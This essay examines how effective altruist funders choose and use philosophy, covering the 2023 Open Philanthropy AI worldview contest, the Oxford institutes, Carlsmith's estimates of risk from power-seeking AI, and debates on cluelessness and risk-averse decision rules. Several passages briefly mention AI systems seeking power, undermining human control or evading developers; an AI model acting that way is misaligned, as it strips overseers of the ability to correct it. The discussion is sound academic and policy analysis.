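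Most of these essays gave reasons to worry less about AI than the funder did. When a reader asked how far they had changed Open Philanthropy's views, Schukraft replied that he "wouldn't interpret these entries as collectively moving our views a ton". He added that it was unsurprising that sceptics won, because the contest had sought the best challenges. Another reader asked whether any entry had changed a judge's mind in one of the ways the rules described, but Schukraft did not answer in the thread. No published evidence shows that any judge's probability moved, though smaller changes may have gone unreported. Schukraft also wrote that the judges sometimes liked a crisp argument for a conclusion they rejected, which suggests that they gave some credit for clarity.

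Readers of the announcement argued most about the essay on financial markets, and several were surprised that it had won a first prize. A smaller dispute concerned how Bates had combined the answers of surveyed forecasters, which was by taking the geometric mean of their odds. If one person gives a catastrophe a 1% chance and another gives it 50%, the ordinary average is 25.5%, but the odds are 1 to 99 and 1 to 1, and their geometric mean corresponds to a probability of about 9%. One commenter preferred the ordinary average, which put Bates's overall figure at 9.7%. Another defended the geometric mean as the better predictor of complex events, and thought the real mistake was treating the stages of the catastrophe as independent. A funder that relies on several advisers has to choose a rule for combining their estimates, and this is the sort of technical question that an expected-value funder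 would pay somebody to answer.

At least one losing entry attacked the whole approach. Matt Beard defended David Hume's empiricism against attempts to forecast AI by reasoning from limited data, which he compared to Descartes' solitary meditations. One reader singled out his essay as an overlooked highlight but found its recommendations vague. One losing entry among 129 is weak evidence about the judges' taste.

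Open Philanthropy also bought probabilities from forecasters. It recommended a $231,000 contract with Good Judgment for superforecasters to assign their own probabilities to the claims in Carlsmith's report. That was slightly more than it paid the six essay winners combined. The largest single award in Schukraft's announcement was a further $75,000, which went to the Forecasting Research Institute for a tournament on existential risk that the funder considered the best recent challenge to its views. The institute had already received two grants totalling $6.3 million. As expected from premise 4, the funder paid for the inputs it needed, but forecasters received more of the money than philosophers did.

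### Two institutes at Oxford

The Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom founded in 2005, brought together philosophers, computer scientists, mathematicians and economists to study humanity's long-run prospects. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave it about $2 million in general support. *Future of Humanity Institute — General Support* (2017) explains that £1 million would enlarge the institute's reserves, then about £327,000, and that most of the rest would pay for junior staff.

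Beckstead, then at Open Philanthropy, investigated the grant. He considered Bostrom a particularly original thinker and his book *Superintelligence* the best strategic analysis of AI risk to date, and he hoped the money would help Bostrom produce more. He credited the other researchers with breadth, "values aligned with effective altruism" and "philosophical sophistication". The funder worried that extra money might achieve much less than the earlier money had, because much of the institute's best work seemed to come from Bostrom, whose own research already had funding. It also thought the institute's staff knew too little about machine learning and biotechnology.

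The funder's published case includes no estimate of good done per dollar, but the worry about Bostrom is a judgement about marginal returns, similar to the heuristics Cotra remembered from those years. The funder listed philosophical skill and shared values as merits in the same sentence, so it is unclear which mattered more.

In 2018 Open Philanthropy recommended much larger awards, up to £13.4 million over three years, for work on AI risk, biosecurity and "macrostrategy", the institute's word for the largest questions about humanity's future. The biggest parts would pay for a training programme and for staff in biosecurity and AI governance. Open Philanthropy's grants list also includes $3.1 million for research scholars in 2021 and $939,263 for doctoral places. Although a philosopher ran the institute, its grants were often for something other than philosophy. According to the Oxford Times,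 Bostrom said that most of the research team were non-philosophers by the end.

The institute closed on 16 April 2024. According to its closing statement, the Faculty of Philosophy froze the institute's fundraising and hiring from 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. Bostrom called this "death by bureaucracy", and his colleague Anders Sandberg described a "gradual suffocation" in a final report quoted in Daily Nous' *The End of the Future of Humanity Institute (updated)*. Both accounts come from the institute's side. By either account, the university stopped the work, so the closure doesn't show that donors had lost interest.

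The Global Priorities Institute opened at Oxford in 2018 to study questions that matter to people who want to do the most good, judged impartially. It was more like an ordinary academic department than Bostrom's group was, with postdoctoral posts, workshops and papers in leading philosophy journals. Chappell names it first among his examples of research institutes when he discusses how effective altruist money can support academic philosophy. It closed at the end of July 2025, and its closing statement gives no reason.

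Its publication list is closer to a census of this kind of philosophy than any grants database. It has about 100 philosophy entries, sorted under the institute's own headings: 40 on the ethics of future generations, 27 on decision theory and ethics, 13 on risks from AI, 9 on digital minds, 6 on political philosophy, and 6 on mind and value. Two-thirds fall under the first two headings. There is no heading for history of philosophy or critical theory, although one paper considers human extinction from a Thomist Christian perspective.

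The figures count papers, not money, and the list includes outside scholars who only used the institute's working paper series. An institute with this mission would produce such a list whatever its donors preferred. But donors chose which institute to support, and that choice could reflect a preference for decision theorists over critical theorists even if no one ever compared their applications.

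### Paid to disagree

Many of those papers oppose the institute's best-known ideas. Thorstad joined as a postdoctoral researcher in 2020, when the pandemic was eliminating other jobs. He told the podcasters Pierson and Gibert, in *David Thorstad*, that his contract required him to spend half his time on longtermism. He spent that time arguing against it, because he thought the movement was leaving work with good evidence, such as global health, for work with less evidence. The institute's list includes his papers against the astronomical value of reducing existential risk, the idea that AI will rapidly improve itself, and the theorems about power-seeking. He now thinks the focus on existential risk from AI has been a mistake, partly because it provoked a backlash against all regulation of AI. The podcast also began with an effective altruism grant, though its hosts say they have editorial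 independence.

Andreas Mogensen, another member of staff, wrote "Maximal Cluelessness", on whether we can have any idea which acts are best in the long run, and a paper on respecting other people's attitudes to risk when we make choices about the far future. He and Thorstad examined an alternative to maximising expected value, in which one looks for options that do well enough across many possible futures. The institute also listed Richard Pettigrew's "Should Longtermists Recommend Hastening Extinction Rather Than Delaying It?", which asks whether longtermists would have to favour hastening extinction, a conclusion most of them would find appalling. The list does not mark Pettigrew as staff or as an affiliate, so the institute may have hosted his paper without paying for it.

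These papers fit a preference for a form of argument much better than a preference for agreeable conclusions, because most of the dissenters use the same tools as the people they criticise. In "Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk", Thorstad accepts that the question should be answered by calculation and argues that others have miscalculated. The judges of the Open Philanthropy contest similarly rewarded an entry that put the likelihood of deceptive alignment below 1%, which is about as far from the funder's outlook as an entrant could go while still arguing in its terms.

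The contest is stronger evidence than Thorstad's work at Oxford, though, because the funder's own employees read the essays and decided which critics to pay. At Oxford the institute chose Thorstad, and its donors probably had no say in what he concluded. Donors who fund academic posts will end up funding some dissent. The journals that published his work, such as *Ethics*, also expect a certain kind of argument, so the profession may have shaped the form of his work more than any funder did.

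A preference for form could still restrict which objections reach a funder. Thorstad can tell a funder that its estimate of existential risk is too high. He would find it harder, within the same form, to argue, as Crary does, that "the most good per dollar" is a confused target. Nobody has won one of these prizes for arguing that, though such an objection might not have been eligible, because the contest asked only about the arrival of AGI and the danger from it.

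### Grants that don't fit

A liking for utilitarian philosophy alone would not explain why Chappell's broadly utilitarian theoretical work has attracted little funding. In *When is Philosophy Worth Funding?* he writes that his university charges around $17,000 to release him from teaching one course. A university prize covered most of one release and an effective altruism fund paid the rest, but the fund would not have paid the full cost of any release. Longview had earlier helped pay for his time on an introductory website on utilitarianism, which he classes as outreach.

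Chappell thinks his theoretical project is a good hits-based bet because new and more appealing ways of thinking about helping others might persuade many people to do more of it, even though nobody can predict how many. He also thinks funders prefer institutes to individuals, but he argues that the best academic outside the institutes probably does better work than the last person an institute would hire. He admits that an academic who already has a salary will do some of the research anyway, which lowers the value of the grant.

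One reply to the post attributes the preference for applied work to expectations about when AGI will arrive. Ideas have time to spread from philosophers to everyone else if AGI is far off, but only work that people can use immediately will matter if it is close. On Beckstead's 2022 estimate of a 20% chance of AGI by 2043, an idea that took twenty years to spread would have about an 80% chance of arriving before AGI. A funder that expected AGI within five years would have little reason to pay for that idea, even if it thought the philosophy was good.

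Another replier disagreed, reporting that a mentor at PIBBSS, a research programme on AI alignment, thought the field needed philosophers working on foundational questions more than it needed additional conventional researchers. The replier agreed with the mentor, and thought that even if AGI was close, people would have to work out some philosophy fast. The two sides disagree about which philosophy would be useful in time, and both could be trying to maximise expected value.

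Chappell's experience is also a single case, and an unsuccessful applicant can easily mistake the rejection of his project for a policy against funding his subject.

Coefficient Giving's closure of its Forecasting Fund is a different kind of counterexample. The fund, which was meant to spread the practice of putting probabilities on future events and checking them later, stopped operating on 30 March 2026. A funder that valued probabilities for their own sake would be unlikely to close this programme. A few months earlier, the fund had been inviting proposals for AI tools that help people forecast and reason, and planned to give about $8–10 million. The *Request for Proposals* now carries a notice that Coefficient Giving expects to support fewer projects than it had announced.

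Despite the closure, Coefficient Giving continues to make key forecasting grants through other funds, including the one for advanced AI. If the people who make AI grants now decide whether a forecast is worth buying, they have to weigh it against everything else that might reduce the risk, as an expected-value rule would recommend. The change would also fit Cotra's account of falling demand for such research after Karnofsky left. Neither notice gives a reason, so both readings are guesses. The invitation listed doctorates in statistics, cognitive science and decision science as examples of a relevant academic background, but did not mention philosophy.

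The philosophers whom these funders now recommend have also moved away from probabilities of catastrophe. Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) describes a non-profit that studies how to manage the arrival of superintelligent AI, and reports that both Longview and Coefficient Giving had evaluated it and were recommending it to donors. It planned to spend between $4.1 million and $5.1 million in 2026, enough for about 13 to 16 full-time staff. Its likely topics for the year were:

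- AI character, including how an AI system should reason about ethics and respond when someone asks for help in seizing power;
- coups that AI makes possible, and safeguards against them;
- what a good future would need beyond survival, such as moral diversity and liberal democracy;
- deals that people might strike with AI systems to make a takeover less likely;
- the governance of space.

Under the first heading, Forethought asks whether instructions or virtues should guide AI systems. That question belongs to an ethical tradition that runs from Aristotle through Anscombe and Foot, whom Crary cites against effective altruism. Answering it doesn't require a probability of doom. The work on AI character has already included some advice to companies on the documents that set out how their models should behave. A funder that wanted only probabilities, decision rules and rankings would have little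 reason to pay for this work.

However, endorsing an organisation does not mean choosing each of its topics. Longview and Coefficient Giving may mainly trust the people, as Open Philanthropy did with Bostrom. Each topic also leads to something that a company or a government could do, which suggests that funders want philosophy that can inform a decision and will accept several kinds. That condition is broader than a preference for decision theory, but it may still exclude much critical work, whose authors often want to question who makes the decisions.

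### What nobody has counted

Nobody seems to have published a count of these funders' philosophy grants by tradition. Chappell, who follows the subject closely, writes that he has no idea what the raw numbers are, even for academic philosophy as a whole. The way funders file their grants makes counting difficult. Open Philanthropy's site, for example, sorted grants by causes such as AI, biosecurity and farm animal welfare, and had no heading for philosophy. Its grants to the Future of Humanity Institute appear under at least three headings, and some of the money went to biosecurity. Anyone counting would have to read each description and decide how to classify people like Thornley, whose theorems about off switches are both decision theory and engineering.

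Figures on refusals are just as scarce, and a preference cannot be measured without them. Suppose a funder supports 40 decision-theoretic philosophers and two critical theorists. If 400 of the first group and 20 of the second applied, each group had a success rate of 10% and the funder showed no preference. If 400 and 100 applied, the rates were 10% and 2%, and the gap would need explaining. Outsiders could not tell these cases apart, because only the 42 grants would be public. Coefficient Giving told applicants to its forecasting programme that it would not give feedback on most rejected proposals, so even rejected applicants have little information about their refusals.

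Equal success rates would not rule out bias by a funder either, because they don't count people who never applied. A critical theorist who read the Future Fund's advice about "analytic philosopher style" might reasonably have decided not to apply. Others might not want money from a technology fortune, particularly if they think, as Crary does, that effective altruism succeeds because it suits the existing economic order. Only the first group's absence would reflect the funder's preference. Many grants also involve no open application, since staff at Coefficient Giving often find the opportunity themselves, and no figures include the people they never thought of approaching.

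Even a large difference in success rates could reflect quality or relevance. Isolating the effect of form would require comparing proposals that raise the same objection in different styles. For example, two philosophers might both argue that a campaign against extinction would help the largest AI companies, one using a model of lobbying and the other a history of earlier scares. If funders repeatedly preferred the model when both arguments were equally relevant to the decision, form would explain the preference.

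The 2023 contest is the best place to start because the numbers of entrants and winners are both public. Six of the 135 entrants won, about 4%. Open Philanthropy encouraged entrants to post their essays publicly, so a reader could gather many of them, sort them by type of argument, and compare the winners with the rest.

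## Usefulness: whether the philosophy has improved funding decisions

A preference for one kind of philosophy does little harm if that kind helps funders choose better. Funders make guesses about the future whether or not they write down probabilities. Defenders of the usefulness explanation can argue that writing down an estimate lets other people find mistakes in it, and that events can sometimes prove it wrong.

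### What people can do with a number

Open Philanthropy asked the outside reviewers of Carlsmith's draft for rough probabilities, even for loosely defined claims. *Alignment report reviewer questions*, the form it gave them, explains that staff found rough figures more helpful than words like "plausible" and "unlikely". Two people who both call a catastrophe unlikely might mean one chance in five and one in ten thousand, and a funder should respond very differently to each.

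Carlsmith (2021), in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, published the figures of the twelve reviewers who eventually agreed to it. He gave the superforecasters' results in a later post, *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. The table compares his figures with those of the superforecasters and three reviewers: Ben Garfinkel, who works on AI governance; Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress; and Thorstad.

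| Claim | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Garfinkel | Kokotajlo | Thorstad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | 65% | 80% | 30% | 77% | 75% |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% | 80% | 90% | 20% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 58% | 15% | 75% | 0.1% |
| Power-seeking | 65% | 25% | 50% | 90% | 30% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% | 30% | 95% | 0.5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 75% | 98% | 98% |
| Stated total | 5% | 1% | 0.4% | 65% | 0.00002% |

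The superforecasters' total risk estimate was lower than Carlsmith's, but they were more worried than he was about the first three claims and much less worried about the last three. They thought that people would probably build systems that are hard to make safe, but that these systems would seldom do a trillion dollars of damage, and that humanity would nearly always recover if they did. Garfinkel disagrees with Carlsmith mostly about Possibility and Alignment difficulty. A funder would study how societies contain technological disasters to settle the first dispute and AI systems to settle the second.

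Asking for a number also showed that the concept of permanent disempowerment was vague. Garfinkel found it hard to assign a probability because he could not tell which futures counted. He asked about *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson's picture of a society run by human minds copied onto computers. Carlsmith replied that the answer depends partly on whether the copies are human and partly on how deliberately people handed over power. Deciding which futures count is a conceptual question, and people can work on it without training in probability.

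Carlsmith did not move far towards the superforecasters' estimates. Their written arguments had not persuaded him, he doubted their record on distant questions, and he regarded the Catastrophe claim as largely a matter of ethics. Adopting their 40% for that claim alone would have cut his total from 5.1% to 2.2%. He accepted that he had to lower his estimate a little, because he would have raised it if theirs had been higher.

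The superforecasters' median probabilities for the six claims multiply to about 0.2%, a fifth of the overall probability they gave directly. Kokotajlo's multiply to 44%, but his direct estimate was 65%. He suspected that splitting an argument into stages pushes people towards low overall estimates, a problem Carlsmith had also recognised.

Some of the figures can be checked before 2070. The philosopher David Wallace gave Possibility 10%, while an anonymous computer scientist gave it more than 99%. If such systems exist by 2035, that will count heavily against Wallace's forecast. Nobody can test Disempowerment or Catastrophe in time to use the result.

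### Whether money moved

Philosophy most clearly influenced these funders in their choice of AI as a cause. Nick Beckstead was one of the first philosophers to argue in detail for putting the far future first, in a 2013 dissertation. He later investigated grants at Open Philanthropy and then helped run the FTX Future Fund, whose grants were explicitly longtermist. He helped make his argument the fund's purpose, though FTX's founders already belonged to the effective altruism movement and might have funded the same causes without him.

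Karnofsky's change of mind is another good candidate for a case where the philosophy influenced funding. In 2012 he argued publicly against donating to the Singularity Institute, one of the first organisations concerned with AI risk. By 2016 he had made AI risk a priority at Open Philanthropy. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out between those dates, but machine learning also advanced quickly, and outsiders cannot tell how much each influenced him.

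Open Philanthropy had been making AI safety grants for about six years when Carlsmith finished his report, so the report came too late to have prompted them. His estimate of the risk could still have changed the size of the budget, especially when he more than doubled it in May 2022. Open Philanthropy has not published an account of any budget rising because of his estimate or falling after the superforecasters put the risk at 1%. The Future Fund promised to redirect money if its probabilities changed enough, but it collapsed before it could be held to that promise.

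Muehlhauser's reasoning about sign uncertainty may have changed more individual grants than any estimate of catastrophic risk, because it led his organisation to hold back from policy goals that might do harm. This is elementary expected-value arithmetic, and Muehlhauser, a grantmaker, did it himself. Refusals of this kind leave no public record, so the list of grants probably understates the influence of such reasoning.

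### How far careful people disagree

The estimates differ so much that they are harder to use as a guide. The reviewers' totals run from Thorstad's 0.00002% to more than 77%, given by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is almost four million times as high. The median is about 3%. Philosophical training does not seem to narrow the range. Thorstad is a philosopher, as are Wallace, who gave 2%, Christian Tarsney, who gave 3.5%, and Ben Levinstein, who gave 12%. Open Philanthropy chose the reviewers, so their estimates are not a representative sample of any profession's views.

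Larger surveys also found wide disagreement. AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. Depending on the question's wording, 38% to 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, though the median answer to most versions was 5%. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI specialist put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Carlsmith cites the tournament as a case in which the groups still disagreed after arguing, but a participant replied that their own group had barely argued.

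A funder can accept a wide range of estimates if they all support the same choice. Greaves and MacAskill assumed a 0.1% chance of catastrophe and estimated that AI safety spending saves 100 lives per $100 in the smallest future they considered, 10^14 lives. Thorstad's probability is 5,000 times lower. Using it instead, and ignoring the difference between a deadline of 2070 and a whole century, reduces the estimate to 0.02 lives per $100, just below the 0.025 for malaria nets. With a future of 10^18 lives, AI safety spending would save 200 lives per $100 even at Thorstad's probability.

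So a millionfold disagreement about the risk would reverse this ranking only for someone who also expects a fairly small future. The ranking depends mostly on the assumed size of the future, and Thorstad has directed much of his criticism at that assumption.

### Small probabilities of enormous futures

His criticism starts from a simple model in which every century carries the same risk *r* of catastrophe. Humanity can then expect to survive (1 − *r*) ÷ *r* more centuries. Removing this century's risk entirely adds one century to that number whatever the value of *r*, raising it from four to five if the risk is 20% and from 99 to 100 if it is 1%.

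This can greatly reduce the longtermist estimates. If each century has ten billion people and a 20% risk of catastrophe, a catastrophe now would mean losing about 50 billion lives instead of 100 trillion. On Greaves and MacAskill's other assumptions, AI safety spending would then save about 0.05 lives per $100, only twice as many as malaria nets.

One can restore the larger figures by supposing that humanity is passing through a "time of perils". In a December 2025 post on Reflective Altruism, Thorstad lists the claims this usually involves: existential risk is now very high, perhaps 10–20% a century; it will fall by a factor of ten thousand or more within a few centuries; and it will then stay low, without exception, for something like a million years.

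Chappell answers that nobody has to think this is probable. On the figures above, a 1% chance of a future with 10^14 lives amounts to an expected trillion lives, twenty times the 50 billion expected under Thorstad's assumption of constant risk. Thorstad calls this move the "nontrivial probability gambit" because it offers a modest-sounding number in place of evidence.

He replies that anyone can invent stories with enormous stakes, such as a future in which everybody has to listen to Christmas carols for ever, and no one gives that story 1%. Most detailed stories about the far future exclude one another, so nearly all of them must have tiny probabilities. He adds that longtermists use the 1% figure repeatedly, for the size of the future, then for the fall in risk, then for the decision rule, and each use shrinks the estimate. A dozen uses multiply to 10^-24, which would reduce Greaves and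 MacAskill's main estimate of 10^24 future lives to a single life. Fewer uses would be enough to threaten their claim that people who reject maximising should also give priority to the far future, since that claim requires the stakes to be vastly higher, not just somewhat higher.

Chappell thinks Thorstad is the overconfident one. He objects that Thorstad seems to rule out settlement of other star systems within two thousand years, which nobody could know. He thinks a rival story matters only if it cancels the original one by making the same action equally likely to do enormous harm.

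The dispute is about how plausible the four claims are together. If each has a 30% probability given the earlier ones, their joint probability is about 0.8%, so Chappell's 1% is not absurd. The joint probability falls to one in 100 million if each has only a 1% probability, and the far future then adds almost nothing. In either case, Thorstad's argument is useful to a funder because it identifies the assumption that most of the money depends on.

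### Not knowing which way the effects run

In *Maximal cluelessness* (2019), Andreas Mogensen accepts that the long run matters most but denies that this helps anyone to rank charities. He compares the Against Malaria Foundation with the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to seriously ill children. By the estimates he uses, about $4,500 spent on nets saves the life of a child under five, while an average wish costs $7,500. Indirect effects make the choice between the two charities hard, even though the direct effects clearly favor nets.

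Researchers disagree about whether saving children raises or lowers the future population, and they disagree even more about whether a larger population would be good. Private funding of bed nets may also have political consequences that are hard to measure. Indirect effects can outweigh direct ones by any amount. Mogensen illustrates this with the story of a priest who said that as a boy he had saved the young Adolf Hitler from drowning in the Danube.

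The usual answer is to assign probabilities to all this and choose the option with the highest expected value. Mogensen calls that naive, since the evidence does not support any exact probability. He instead represents the donor's beliefs by a set of probability functions, each consistent with the evidence. He suggests the maximality rule, under which a donor should prefer one option to another only if it has the higher expected value under every function in the set.

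Suppose nets do 100 units of direct good and a wish does 1. On one reasonable set of probabilities the indirect effects of the nets are worth 500 units, and on another they are worth −600. The nets' total is then 600 or −500, against 1 for the wish, so neither option is better on both sets and the rule permits either. If the indirect effects were between −50 and 50 on every reasonable set, the nets would always be better. The result therefore depends on whether the uncertain effects are larger than the known ones, which a longtermist would find hard to deny.

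The rule has drawbacks, some of which Mogensen acknowledges. With three options, it can permit one that is not the best on any probability function. If grant A is worth 60 on one function and 0 on the other, grant B is worth 0 and 60, and grant C is worth 25 on both, the rule permits C. A rule that permits nearly everything also gives a grantmaker no practical help, though that does not make it false.

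Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, takes up the response that Mogensen calls naive, which is to estimate expected value anyway. On this view, a funder that seems to have no probability for an outcome may have a fragile one, which further evidence could easily change. It should still act on its best estimate, but pay more for research that could change that estimate. Muehlhauser's organisation did much the same when it favoured research over policy goals because it could not tell whether those goals would do good or harm.

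### A risk-averse case for hastening extinction

Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, keeps the longtermists' values and probabilities and changes only their decision rule. He begins with a birdwatcher, Sheila, who enjoys each new species equally. She can visit a reserve where she will certainly see 49 new species, or one where she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The second has the higher expected value, at 50, but it seems reasonable for her to choose the first.

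Lara Buchak, a philosopher, has developed a theory that allows this, called risk-weighted expected utility. An outcome's weight is no longer its probability. One takes the probability of doing at least that well and the probability of doing better, transforms both with a function *R*, and subtracts:

weight = *R*(probability of at least this outcome) − *R*(probability of a better one)

If *R*(*x*) = *x*, the result is ordinary expected value. If *R*(*x*) = *x*^1.5, bad outcomes get more weight and good ones get less. Someone with that attitude would value 35 species for certain about as much as an even chance of 100.

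Pettigrew then describes four futures. In the best, ten billion people live extremely happy lives for a billion years, which he counts as 10^19 units of value. In the worst, the same number suffer for as long. The last two columns follow from his assumptions.

| Future | Value | Probability | Contribution to expected value | Contribution with *R*(*x*) = *x*^1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10^19 | 1 in 100,000 | 10^14 | 3 × 10^11 |
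| Middling | 10^11 | about 99% | 10^11 | 10^11 |
| Extinction within a century | 10^4 | 1% | 100 | 150 |
| Long and miserable | −10^19 | 1 in 10 million | −10^12 | −1.5 × 10^12 |

A happy future is a hundred times as likely as a miserable one and outweighs it by the same factor in expected value. Under the risk-averse rule, the miserable future outweighs the happy one about five times, so humanity's survival has negative value overall. A charity that lowers the chance of extinction by one in 100,000 adds about a billion units of expected value, but under the risk-averse rule it does harm, and a charity that peacefully raised the chance of extinction would do good.

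A funder could reply that it is not risk-averse. Pettigrew answers with the example of eight hikers, roped together, whose leader must decide alone whether to attempt a dangerous stretch. Five would want to go on and three would not. He thinks she should turn back, because people who choose for others and might harm them should give extra weight to the more cautious. If he is right, a funder choosing for future people, many of whom will be risk-averse, should choose cautiously whatever its own attitude to risk.

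The conclusion holds whatever the initial probability of extinction. It fails, with this *R*, if art, knowledge and similar goods make the happy future somewhat more than 2.5 times as valuable without making the miserable one worse. It also fails if the miserable future is a tenth as likely as Pettigrew assumed. Pettigrew does not claim to have proved that anyone should hasten extinction. He expects many readers to treat the result as a refutation of the longtermists' values or of consequentialism, the view that outcomes alone decide which acts are right, but he is agnostic himself.

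Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024) dispute each step in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, a reply that Longview helped to fund. Many people will feel that the hikers' leader should turn back, but Kowalczyk and Venkatesh think a duty not to impose serious danger on people who have not agreed to it explains this feeling more naturally than averaging attitudes to risk does. They claim only that the example gives Pettigrew's principle little support, not that such a duty exists. Future people raise a further problem, because our choices affect who will exist and how cautious they will be. Suppose a child born now would have a risky life and grow up timid, while a child born later would have a safe life and grow up bold. The timid child's attitude counts against the gamble of having a child now, and the bold child's attitude counts in favour of it, so whichever child the parents have, they should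 have had the other. Mogensen's *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* makes the related objection that no known way of combining people's attitudes both respects them and works when the population depends on the choice.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh's practical objection is the strongest for a funder. Even someone who cares above all about avoiding a miserable future would do better to work against its likely causes, such as permanent totalitarianism, than to try to bring about extinction. Such an attempt would probably involve war, engineered disease or reckless AI development, all of which could leave survivors in the kind of future it was meant to prevent.

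They also find an odd result in Buchak's theory. In their example, civilisations on two planets will either both become utopias (a 70% chance, worth 100 units each) or both become dystopias (30%, worth −100 each). Humanity can end itself now, or wait for technology that has an even chance of letting it also prevent civilisation on the other planet. With the risk function *R*(*x*) = *x*^2, ending now is worth −2 and waiting is worth −15.5, so people who reject the gamble for humanity would give up the chance to prevent it on the other planet.

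This debate is useful in practice because it separates helping humanity survive from preventing a terrible future, two aims that the phrase "reducing existential risk" combines. A funder with a cautious decision rule would put more money into preventing a terrible future than one that maximised expected value. The debate is unlikely to lead any grantmaker to fund efforts to cause extinction, nor should it.

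### Futures with no expected value

The expected value of the future may not even exist. Wilkinson (2026), in *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, uses the Pasadena game, in which a player tosses a coin until it lands heads. If that takes *n* tosses, the player wins 2^*n* ÷ *n* when *n* is odd and loses that amount when *n* is even. Multiplying each payoff by its probability gives the series 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 and so on.

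The terms approach about 0.69 when added in that order and about 1.04 when two gains are added before each loss, and other orders can give any total. The game therefore has no expected value, and neither does any gamble that includes a chance of playing it, however small. If such a game might ever be played for moral stakes, or if the value of the future has a similar distribution, then expected value theory cannot compare any two grants, or even imply that a grant is as good as an identical one.

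One way to avoid the problem is to give the game a probability of zero, on the grounds that we know nobody will ever play it. Wilkinson thinks there is a better argument that the future itself behaves like the game. He concludes that several proposed repairs to the theory fail, but that a stronger extension of it can compare the options. Another solution is to become sensitive to risk, though he does not favour it.

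A funder wouldn't notice this problem in a calculation about lead paint, because the largest possible benefit is limited. A funder could also set a limit on how good or bad the future can be. This restores a definite answer, but the answer may then depend on the limit. The practical lesson for AI grants is close to Thorstad's, that an expected-value estimate dominated by the rarest and largest outcomes is only as reliable as the reasons for believing in those outcomes.

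### Rankings under other rules

Rethink Priorities has examined how much the choice of decision rule changes the ranking of causes. Its researchers modelled several attitudes to risk and also looked at how existential risk work ranks when only the next few generations count.

| Rule or assumption | Effect on the ranking |
|---|---|
| Maximise expected value, counting the far future | Existential risk work has astronomical value only under a few of the assumptions tested |
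| Maximise expected value, counting a few generations | Existential risk work competes with animal welfare, and probably beats global health by no more than ten times |
| Give extra weight to the worst outcomes | Existential risk work and help for insects gain, and long shots at enormous benefits lose |
| Avoid making no difference or making things worse | Help for humans gains over help for shrimps, and help for existing people over help for possible people |
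| Avoid uncertain probabilities | Grants whose plausible probabilities vary widely lose |
| Contractualism | The surest global health programmes win |

The third row and Pettigrew both use Buchak's theory but reach opposite conclusions about preventing extinction, because they assume different worst outcomes. Caution favours preventing extinction if that is the worst outcome, but it can favour extinction if the worst outcome is a billion years of misery. The decision rule cannot settle which outcome is worst, though historians of tyranny or slavery could help answer that question.

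A funder that maximised expected value could use this table to find the decisions on which its rule matters most. Rethink Priorities did not recommend a particular split of money between causes, but it showed that the ranking depends on the choice of decision rule, which evidence about grants cannot settle. A funder that has never considered other rules has in effect made that choice without noticing.

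### Users who do not calculate expected value

If this philosophy is useful in itself, people who have no interest in maximising expected value should want it too. AI developers are the obvious group to check. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all published frameworks that name dangerous capabilities and require stronger safeguards when a model reaches them. A developer can apply these thresholds without knowing the probability of extinction or the number of future people.

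Some of the ideas in them nonetheless come from the same literature. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework includes levels of "instrumental reasoning", meant to indicate when a model could undermine human control. Bostrom popularised the underlying worry, that a system might resist control because control obstructs its other goals, and Thorstad and Gallow have tried to weaken it. Anthropic hired Carlsmith in 2025, and Forethought's philosophers have advised companies on how their models should behave.

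Governments have borrowed in much the same way. In the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, 28 countries and the European Union acknowledged that AI might cause catastrophic harm, and mentioned the problems of controlling it and aligning it with human intent. California's 2025 law on frontier AI covers incidents in which a model evades its developer's control, among others, if they could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. That damage threshold is a thousandth of the one in Carlsmith's fourth claim, and officials can enforce the law without accepting any of his probabilities.

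Longtermist rankings have spread much less widely, and public economics partly explains why. Mogensen notes that economists who assess long-term projects usually count later benefits for less simply because they are later, which most philosophers reject. Even at 1% a year, a life a thousand years from now counts for about a twenty-thousandth of a life today. A treasury that discounted this way could still give AI high priority, but for the sake of people alive now and their near descendants.

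Outside users have therefore taken up concepts and arguments about how AI systems might go wrong more readily than probabilities, decision rules or rankings. This is evidence that philosophers such as Bostrom and Carlsmith are useful, but much weaker evidence that everyone needs the particular inputs in premise 3. These users are also less independent of the funders than they look. Amodei did the mathematics for Karnofsky's post on expected value before he ran Anthropic, Carlsmith joined Anthropic from Open Philanthropy, and some of the funders' grants were meant to train people for careers in AI policy. Better evidence would come from a ministry or company with no such ties that sought out this work and changed a decision because of it.

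## Funders' methods: habit, training and comparison with other funders

The funders want probabilities and rankings that companies and governments have mostly not pursued, and the reason may be how funders work. A funder that measures everything in one unit may overlook whatever it cannot express in that unit. Grantmakers and grantees may have learned the same habits in the same places. Funders may also be paying philosophers to defend a method they already use. Any of these explanations could be true without the others.

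### What a single unit leaves out

The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Mitchell Stevens call turning different qualities into amounts of one thing, as prices and school rankings do, "commensuration". They argued in 1998 that it makes comparison much easier but also makes whatever the measure omits seem irrelevant. Espeland had studied the United States government's plan for a dam in Arizona that would have flooded the home of the Yavapai people of Fort McDowell. Most of them refused to sell their land. Recording their refusal as a very high price would misdescribe it, because they objected to putting any price on the land.

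Coefficient Giving treats a year of healthy life as worth about the same as raising 200 people's incomes by 1%. Each of those rises is worth about 500 $CG. Suppose one programme raises 400 people's incomes by 1% but costs one person a year of healthy life, and another raises 200 people's incomes by 1% and harms nobody:

with the harm: 400 × 500 − 100,000 = 100,000 $CG
without the harm: 200 × 500 = 100,000 $CG

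Someone who sees only the totals cannot tell the programmes apart. A contractualist would think the most important difference between them is the harm to one person.

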